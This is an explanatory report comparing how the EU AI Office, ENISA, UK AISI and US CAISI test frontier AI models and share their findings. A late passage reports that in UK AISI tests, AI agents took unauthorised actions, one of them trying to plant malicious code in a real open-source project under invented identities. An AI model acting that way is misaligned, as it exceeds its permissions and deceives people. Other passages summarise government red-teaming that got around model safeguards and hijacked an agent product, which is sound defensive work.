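# The EU AI Office and US–UK cooperation in testing frontier AI models

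## Who assesses frontier models, and what it means to recognise an assessment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, build these models and run the first tests of what the models can do. Since 2023 governments have also set up their own bodies to examine the models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do this by agreement with the developers, and have worked closely with each other. The European Commission's AI Office is a regulator that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's 2024 AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is separate from the AI Office and began testing frontier models in 2026.

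These bodies ask similar questions about the same few models. Whether one can use another's findings depends first on what kind of body each is.

### The four bodies

The British institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National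 Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community.

Sources disagree about how much this changed. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* treats the new remit as a clear break with the original one, while Kyle's statement in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) presents the new name as a better description of what the team had always done. The institute has no regulatory powers, so it relies on companies' permission to test closed models.

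The American body has changed more. President Joe Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to NBC News Clone's *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News report. The institute was placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists CAISI's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The US office best placed to share test results with the AI Office therefore also has instructions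 to resist the kind of law that the AI Office enforces.

By October 2026 CAISI had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most of its published work carries the older name. Its place in government has also become less settled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. A month later, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The halt in publication matters because foreign regulators could read public reports without asking permission.

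The European Commission created the AI Office on 24 January 2024, before the AI Act was adopted. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the Office in DG CONNECT, the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology. The Office's tasks include developing benchmarks for general-purpose models, investigating breaches of the rules and carrying out evaluations. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) explains that duties for the developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office is the only one of the four that regulates the companies whose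 models it examines.

An EU regulation set up ENISA in 2004 as the European Network and Information Security Agency, and according to ENISA its current legal basis is the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. ENISA's *Who we are* describes its ordinary work as contributing to cyber policy, supporting certification schemes and helping member states prepare for attacks. The Commission was reviewing the agency's role in 2025, and the think tank interface argued that the EU should either give it more money and staff or narrow its tasks. ENISA cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, because the AI Act gives that power to the Commission. However, it supports DG CONNECT, so its findings can reach the regulator fairly directly.

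### What an evaluation measures

A model evaluation is a controlled test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards work. To assess the risk of cyberattacks, for example, testers might build a simulated company network, give the model the tools an intruder would have, and set a goal such as copying a protected file. They run the test many times and compare the model's success rate with that of earlier models or skilled people.

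Biology and chemistry are harder to test because nobody can responsibly run the test to completion. Testers use substitutes such as written problems marked by experts, or trials in which one group does a harmless but related task with the model's help and another does it without. The difference between the groups' results is the model's "uplift". NIST's draft guide to evaluating uplift is open for public comment until February 2027.

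All of these assessments require access to the model. An unreleased frontier model sits on its developer's own computers, so an outsider needs either the developer's permission or a legal power to test it. Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists an assessment of one such model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

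Testers want access before release so that the developer can still respond to their findings by strengthening its filters, delaying the launch or limiting who gets the model, and the owners of vulnerable software can start on repairs. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, to a selected group of organisations. UK AISI tested it while access was still limited, and according to The Decoder, the British AI minister said the institute had already acted on what it found.

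Testers also ask for safeguards-off versions, which are copies of a model with its refusals and filters reduced or removed. If an ordinary copy refuses to write an attack program, the tester learns that the refusal works but learns very little about whether the model could have written the program. That capability matters because users find ways around refusals, and a thief who steals the model can remove them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, notes that developers frequently give CAISI such versions. Results from a safeguards-off version describe what the model could do in the worst case but are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer will encounter. A reader who does not know which version the testers used can badly misjudge the risk.

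Test results can themselves be dangerous. A single success rate reveals little, but the full record of a cyber test may contain a working attack on software that people still use. In biology or chemistry, the marking scheme may amount to a list of the steps that experts consider hardest, with the answers. Even the choice of questions reveals what a government worries about. The Mythos case made this a concrete concern for Europeans. The Next Web reported that the model had found vulnerabilities in systems that European banks, governments and infrastructure operators rely on, while no European institution could see the findings.

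Such material is sensitive but not necessarily classified. Governments protect classified information by law and show it only to people with a security clearance and a need to know. A company's own list of unrepaired flaws can do great harm if malicious people obtain it, even if no government has classified it. Sharing that list depends on the company's consent and the recipient's computer security.

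### What makes the AI Office civilian

People call the AI Office the civilian body among the four because of the law it implements and the organisations it works with. Its place in government does not set it apart, since none of the four is a military or intelligence service. UK AISI belongs to a science ministry and CAISI to a commerce department.

The AI Act is essentially a product law. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes it as a set of harmonised, risk-based rules meant to protect safety and fundamental rights. The EU usually regulates goods, from toys to lifts, through harmonised rules, with one set of requirements for the whole single market and penalties for anyone who sells a product that fails them. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes national security, which is the responsibility of the member states. Similarly, the decision that founded the AI Office leaves foreign and security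 policy to the EU's diplomatic service.

Despite this exclusion, a commercial model that can break into a hospital's network is still a product on the market, and its developer must still address that risk under the Act. The AI Office may therefore examine cyber or biological capabilities as product hazards. But it has no national security mission of its own, and so lacks the standing relationships that UK AISI and CAISI have. UK AISI works with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI's mandate refers to unclassified evaluations, but its 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the US government may take part. The EU was at an earlier stage. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that after Anthropic made the offer in June 2026, the talks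 turned to building a framework for "secure access".

### Three degrees of recognition

Recognising another body's assessment can mean three things, which differ considerably in what they require. In an invented example, a company is about to release a model called Heron. UK AISI tests whether Heron, with its safeguards turned off, can take control of a simulated company network, and it succeeds in six out of ten attempts.

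Receiving an assessment is the lightest degree of recognition. UK AISI sends the AI Office a summary, which officials there can use to ask the company more precise questions, but they don't base any decision on the British result. This requires only permission to share the summary and a channel that both sides trust.

Relying on an assessment goes further. The developer has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code from 2025 that companies can use to show that they meet the Act's duties. It therefore gives the AI Office a Model Report on Heron's risks, tests and safeguards, which rates the cyber risk as low. The AI Office cites the six successes as evidence that the rating is wrong and asks for stronger safeguards. The judgement is still the Office's own, and the Office has to be able to defend it if the company objects. A summary will probably not be enough for that, because officials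 would need to know how the testers built the network, what tools Heron had and how much human help it got.

The strongest degree of recognition is acceptance in law, where a legal instrument provides that a UK AISI test counts as the evaluation that EU law requires. The company submits the British report, and neither the company nor the AI Office repeats the work. This requires action by lawmakers or treaty negotiators as well as trust between UK AISI and the AI Office.

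The same scale applies in the other direction, except that a European document could not replace a legal step, because neither UK AISI nor CAISI licenses models. Either body could still receive the Model Report on Heron and rely on it when planning tests.

Even the middle degree of recognition would be useful to the AI Office. Civil society groups pointed out in a November 2026 open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A test by an experienced foreign body is one way to verify them, and the EU would not have to build the capacity for it.

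UK AISI and CAISI already have an arrangement of this sort with each other, which covers joint testing and shared access to models, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The table compares their position with the EU's. The figures for the AI Office come from Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The entry on ENISA's tests comes from The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

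| | EU: AI Office and ENISA | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | AI Office: can demand documents and access, restrict models and impose fines. ENISA: none under the AI Act | None | None; voluntary agreements |
| Technical access | ENISA testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 | By agreement, in some cases before release | By agreement, before release, often with safeguards off; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
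| Classified information | No such task in the AI Office's founding decision | Works with defence and national security bodies | Agreements support testing in classified environments |
| Staff and money | AI Office: over 140 staff, with 36 to just over 40 in the safety unit | More than 100 technical staff | $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget |

Some people respond to this asymmetry by arguing that the most sensitive testing should stay among governments that already trust each other with secrets, and that the EU should receive only what those governments choose to share. Others argue that a regulator with legal powers does not need to be invited, and still others that the EU should build its own testing capacity with security clearances.

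## The case for keeping sensitive testing among security partners

Supporters of limiting testing to a small group argue that test records are dangerous, and that the most informative tests produce the most dangerous records. A quiz on hacking terms is safe to publish but nearly useless. They think the logs of realistic attacks should stay with people who hold security clearances, work on protected computers and face prosecution if they leak them.

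The tests also rely on secret information. To check whether a model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon, testers have to know which advice is right, and American law keeps much of that knowledge secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, on an automatic filter for nuclear misuse. Anthropic reported that it was already running the filter on real conversations and that early data suggested it worked well. In ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, argues more broadly that tests for national security risks depend on expertise that only bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI, and the agencies they work with, have.

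A government that shares any of this has reason to start with a partner whose vetting, computer security and record on leaks it already knows. Britain and the United States have exchanged secret intelligence since the Second World War. A new recipient might be just as careful, but nobody could be sure until it had held material that others wanted to steal.

Developers may also be more candid with UK AISI and CAISI, which cannot fine anyone. A company that gives a regulator a list of its model's unfixed flaws may be supplying the evidence for a fine. It has less to fear from showing half-finished safeguards and known weaknesses to the two institutes.

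### How the US–UK arrangement works

The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, five months after announcing their institutes. According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do research together and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to share information across all their work, within the limits of national laws and contracts.

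The limit on contracts matters because each institute gets its models through agreements with developers, so a company that lends a model to one institute can restrict what that institute shares with the other. The summary also describes throughout what the partners "intend" to do, which suggests a plan rather than an obligation.

In August 2024 the American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said the institute planned to work closely with its British partner to give the two companies feedback on safety.

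That autumn, the two institutes ran their first joint test of an unreleased model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the company their findings before the model's release on 22 October 2024. NIST published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, on 19 November. It covers biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

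Although the testing was described as joint, the institutes ran separate tests and reported separate results. In the American team's cyber test of 40 public challenges, the new model solved 32.5%, against 35% for the best of the older models compared, a difference of one challenge. The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On those at "apprentice" level, the new model solved 36%, against 29% for the best older one. An official who had only the American result would have seen no progress in hacking skill, though the British result indicated some. NIST cautions that small differences may fall within the margin of error, but two teams with different tests still have good reason to compare results.

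In the American team's tests, the model averaged 57% on tasks that involved improving an AI system, compared with 48% for the best older model. The British team found almost no change in software engineering (66% against 64%) and a larger one in general reasoning (47% against 35%). Both teams could get around the model's safeguards, the Americans with publicly known techniques and the British with a mixture of public and private ones.

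In biology, only the American results appeared, because UK AISI decided not to publish its own "at this time". NIST gives no reason for the decision, so it doesn't show that the work was classified. NIST also doesn't say whether the American team saw the British findings.

In December 2024 the institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1 model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and again presented British methods and results in separate chapters.

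An exercise with Singapore in October and November 2024 used much less sensitive material. According to NIST, the three countries' institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B on familiar public benchmarks, including one for performance in fourteen languages. The participants knew that some of these tests were probably too easy to distinguish good models from better ones, but they wanted practice working together. By the end of 2024, the US–UK pair was testing unreleased models while a wider group practised on a public one. The April memorandum did not require this division, and it committed both governments to developing similar collaborations with other countries.

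### What the companies handed over in 2025

The best evidence for the argument about candour comes from two company posts of 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI spent months attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse, starting that May. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without safeguards, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. It also turned off some defences, including account bans, so that the testers could study parts of the system one at a time.

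The UK AISI and OpenAI teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguard, and UK AISI would test it again. This work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to changes in engineering, enforcement and training. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find general methods of evasion, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings.

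CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. It found two new flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let an outsider control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

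This is a very strong example for supporters of a small circle. For a short time a government team held a working attack on a commercial product, and sending it to a long list of foreign offices would have been reckless. But the danger lasted only until the repair, and OpenAI later described the attack publicly. The case therefore supports delayed sharing much better than permanent secrecy. Findings about biological weapons are harder to handle this way, because a software update can't remove the knowledge.

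Anthropic was similarly open. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it gave both institutes early versions of its filters and a range of models, from fully protected to unprotected. It also shared the design of its safeguards, its records of known vulnerabilities and the live scores its filters gave each attempted attack. The teams were in daily contact during critical periods. One attack led Anthropic to redesign the structure of its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

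A company might well hesitate to give such records to a body that could fine it. Still, the companies wrote these accounts themselves and had little reason to describe anything they had held back. The accounts also don't show that the companies were open because the testers couldn't fine them, since free work by skilled testers would be attractive anyway. ENISA can't fine AI developers under the AI Act either, yet it needed months of talks before it could test Mythos 5. Its findings may reach a regulator that does impose fines, which might explain the delay, but nobody has published evidence that it does.

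The posts give less detail about what the institutes shared with each other. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's evaluations as done in partnership with UK AISI. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the collaboration successful and says it shows the value of the US–UK partnership. But neither company describes one institute passing its results to the other.

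### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements build on earlier partnerships, renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions to the centre. NIST said that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had not released. NIST did not list the evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how many concerned cyberattacks or weapons, or how many used versions of models with safeguards off.

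CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists from several government agencies, so it does not have to supply all the expertise itself. Through the taskforce, evaluators from other agencies regularly give CAISI feedback. A standards body can therefore obtain a model from a company under a voluntary agreement and have people who know about weapons or intelligence work examine it.

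The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be" tested there, but NIST's wording establishes only that the agreements allow it. Some form of classified testing seems to have begun soon afterwards. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the United States has run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026, alongside CAISI's evaluations.

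Britain does not appear in the May announcement, although it appeared in the August 2024 one. The omission may mean little, since Microsoft made an agreement with UK AISI at about the same time to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards. But one stated purpose of CAISI's agreements is to help the US government understand international AI competition, and the government may not want to share everything it learns about that, even with a close ally.

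### UK AISI, the intelligence agencies and the older treaties

Some of UK AISI's links to the British security services are public. One of its declared partners, the National Cyber Security Centre, is part of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that intercepts and decodes foreign communications. In 2023, the head of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser sat on the advisory board of the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it also created a team on criminal misuse that works with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

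These facts show regular contact and make it likely that intelligence about real attackers influences which tests the institute chooses. They don't show how many of its staff hold clearances or what secret material those staff see.

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute and has since left to found a company, told CEPA that the partnership with the US government is "very robust". The article attributes this strength to Britain's place in the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group that also includes the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Bradley is well placed to know how officials think, but the remark is an opinion about the basis of the partnership, not evidence that test results are shared through intelligence channels.

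The Five Eyes grew out of a March 1946 agreement, later known as UKUSA, to exchange communications intelligence. This includes intercepted messages, the methods used to decode them and knowledge of foreign communications systems. The agreement would clearly cover a GCHQ report on a foreign group's intercepted plans to use an AI model in an attack. A laboratory test of an American company's model is different because it doesn't involve intercepting foreign communications.

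The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 is narrower. It allows the two countries to exchange secret information about nuclear weapons and military reactors and, since later amendments, certain materials and components. It could matter if a test produced real weapon design information, because American law protects that information even when an AI model generates it. The agreement does not apply to testing whether a model can hack into a bank's computer systems.

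A general security agreement from 1961 is probably more useful in practice. It commits each government to protect classified information it receives from the other, so an American agency that wanted to send Britain a classified test report would not have to negotiate new handling rules. But each government still decides what to send. None of the three gives UK AISI a right to see an American evaluation or obliges Britain to hand over its own.

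No public document shows CAISI and UK AISI exchanging classified results. The published record contains a memorandum on sharing information, two joint reports on unreleased models and statements that the partnership continues. Anything more is inferred from the general closeness of the two states. That inference is reasonable, particularly since successful classified exchanges would leave little public trace. But it is too weak to support the claim that the AI Office is shut out of an established classified channel between the institutes, because nobody outside government can confirm that one exists.

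### Washington's lead as a security asset

The argument so far treats Britain as a natural security partner of the United States, but Keegan McBride, director of science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, doubts that Washington will keep seeing it that way. In September 2026, news broke that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, McBride called this "just the start of what is to come" and said that any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years is "unserious".

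McBride reasons that Washington increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset. Britain has encouraged a network of safety institutes that depend on early access to American models. The British see this as cooperation on a common danger, but an American official could see it as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. A long history of shared secrets does not remove that worry, because an ally can be discreet and still publish a finding that delays an American product or prompts calls to regulate it.

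American policy in the preceding months gives this reading some support. A June 2026 executive order provides for a voluntary preview of the most capable models for the US government alone, before any "trusted partner" sees them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the threshold for deciding which models qualify is classified. The directive issued later that month barred foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

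McBride's prediction seemed to come true within weeks. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report. A senior American official said that Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

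The two reasons lead to different policies. If the concern is the security of American networks, Britain has to wait but can test the model later. But a long American review could use up the time before release, when a developer can most easily change its safeguards. If the companies' nationality is reason enough, Britain has no claim to early access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that UK AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though access was otherwise restricted to selected American organisations. Both cases count against a strong version of McBride's view, in which Washington has settled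 on keeping foreign testers away. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which British access is a favour that Washington can suspend whenever it likes.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objects to the exclusion on safety grounds. In social media remarks reported by The Next Web, he called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right about capacity, excluding UK AISI removes the stronger of the two government testers. CAISI's budget is about an eighth of UK AISI's, which supports his claim, but this comparison leaves out the specialists CAISI can borrow through TRAINS. They may know more than anyone in London about nuclear weapons, for example, although they don't replace a large permanent team that builds and runs tests.

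Recent British results illustrate what would be lost. In April 2026 UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August the institute reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 test runs, and that Mythos 5 had taken 17 of those actions. This information is as useful to American officials as to British ones, because the same models run on American networks.

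The August finding also suggests that keeping tests among trusted partners isn't enough to make them safe. Security clearances reduce the risk that a person will leak a dangerous result, but they don't stop a model from acting outside the laboratory. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to Ticong, one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

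McBride could accept all of this, because he is predicting how Washington will behave, not disputing Brundage's claim about what would make people safer. Governments sometimes give up useful knowledge to keep control. In practice, the two disagree about whether American officials will think British testing is worth the loss of control. The October reversal suggests that at least some do, although the administration has not explained it publicly.

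Two days after the reported reversal, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced closer cooperation with Canada's safety institute, including more information sharing on frontier risks and possible coordinated evaluations. Such a partnership can pool staff and methods, but it cannot replace access to American companies' models. UK AISI had no legal means of obtaining that access during the 17 days the White House request stood. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observe in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation would change that.

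## The case that a regulator with legal powers needs no invitation

Supporters of the EU's approach expect any institute that tests by agreement to end up in the position UK AISI was in while the White House request stood, because a company can withdraw its permission at any time and a foreign government can pressure the company.

The AI Office does not need a company's permission. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that before 2 August 2026 it could only approach developers informally, but that afterwards "the office can compel". According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the powers reach any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. They therefore cover developers that would never invite a British tester in. The AI Office can also act on what it learns by demanding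 improvements, imposing a fine or having the model taken off the market, whereas UK AISI can only urge the company to improve Heron's safeguards if it finds them too weak.

Commission officials have defended these powers. Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology, said on 9 October 2026 that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In July 2025, when companies were lobbying for a delay, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no pause and no grace period.

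Regnier was right about frontier models, since enforcement began on schedule. But lawmakers did postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Legal powers can therefore be removed too, but that takes new legislation, whereas the White House held up British access with a request to two companies.

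### One model's route through the Act

How much the AI Office can learn without an invitation depends on what a developer is legally required to give it, and when. Suppose Heron's developer is an American company that plans to sell the model in the EU.

The extra duties apply to models that pose systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model does so once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would reach that number in about 12 days. The company can argue that Heron is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

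Article 52 requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power long in advance, so the notification may arrive before training ends. The AI Office can therefore know that Heron exists months before the public does, though it won't yet know what Heron can do.

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of every size, though open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from some requirements. The company must write technical documentation and keep it up to date, give useful information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It has to give the technical documentation to the AI Office only when the office asks for it.

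Article 55 adds four duties for a company whose model has systemic risk. The company must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the buildings and machines that house it. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

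The Code of Practice turns these short, general duties into a procedure. Its safety and security chapter is built around two documents: a safety framework, which is the company's standing policy for judging risk in all its most capable models, and a Model Report, which applies that policy to a single model. The table lists what Heron's developer would have to produce if it had signed the code.

| Document | Main contents | When it is due |
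|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | Evidence that the model meets the threshold or will meet it | Within two weeks |
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | Design, training process, data, computing and energy use; for systemic-risk models, also evaluation methods and results | On request |
| Safety framework (Code) | Levels of risk the company will accept, safeguards for each level, points in development that trigger tests, and who is responsible | Confirmed within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release; AI Office gets it within five business days |
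| Model Report (Code) | Description of the model, risk analysis and test results, safeguards, outside evaluators' reports, and reasons for going ahead | By release; the full version may follow up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report |
| Serious-incident report (Article 55 and Code) | What happened, the harm, the model's part in it and the company's response | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

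The shortest of those incident deadlines is two days and applies to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A company that still lacks some of the facts by then must record which are missing and report what it knows.

The deadline for the Model Report weakens the case for compulsion, because the company can submit the report on the day it releases Heron. The Code gives the AI Office no time to study the report before release, and neither the Code nor the Act makes release depend on the Office's approval. If invited, UK AISI might by then have spent weeks attacking the model and watching the company fix it. The Code also lets a company redact passages where national security law requires it.

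In the report, the company must still explain to the AI Office why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions it would no longer do so. Officials can later compare that explanation with what happened. UK AISI can ask for the same reasoning, and a helpful company may well provide it, but a company that declines faces no penalty.

### Who signed the Code

Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories, and Microsoft also signed. When the Code opened for signature in summer 2025, Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. The first list of signatories, published that August, included no Chinese developers.

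Refusing to sign the Code doesn't release a company from Articles 53 and 55. Meta need not write a Model Report, but it still has to evaluate a systemic-risk model, reduce the risks and prove that it has done so. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more, and more detailed, requests for information. A company can therefore avoid the Code's format but not the regulator, whereas it can ignore a request from UK AISI.

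### What the AI Office can demand

The Act gives these powers to the Commission, which exercises them mainly through the AI Office. They run from a letter to a ban.

The mildest power is the request for information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a company for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach, but it must give the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

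Evaluating the model itself comes with more conditions. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it if the information already gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The second ground applies particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. In either case, the Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. It can then demand access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send questions to a model, or through other means, including source code.

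The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, shows how much "other means" can cover. It lets officials demand the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and access to the computers that run it. They may ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it works. They can also claim every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and can require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did.

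On paper, this exceeds anything OpenAI or Anthropic described giving UK AISI in 2025. The regulation does not explicitly mention versions of a model without safeguards, but it forbids technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. A tester assessing what Heron can do in the worst case would have a good argument that its refusals are such a constraint.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. It must also check their information security, and the developer can object to a particular expert. These precautions are sensible, but people who know how to test frontier models have often learned by working with the companies that build them. Christoph describes the pool of qualified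 independent evaluators as even thinner than the Office's own small safety unit.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* lists the remedies available if the AI Office finds a problem. The Commission may request that a company comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a company reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so somebody has to test the model first. Oddly, withdrawal is the harsher remedy but has no such condition. It need only be necessary and appropriate, though a court would probably want strong evidence anyway.

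Before the Commission requests a measure, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

The Commission can back these powers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. activeMind.legal's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information, refusing access and disregarding a measure. It contains no lower tier, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for withholding information or access. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it at least 21 days to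 answer the preliminary findings in writing.

That procedure is too slow for an emergency, so the July regulation also provides for interim measures. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings. But it must first find, at least provisionally, that the company has infringed the Act, so it cannot use interim measures against a dangerous model whose developer has broken no rule.

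### What happens to the secrets

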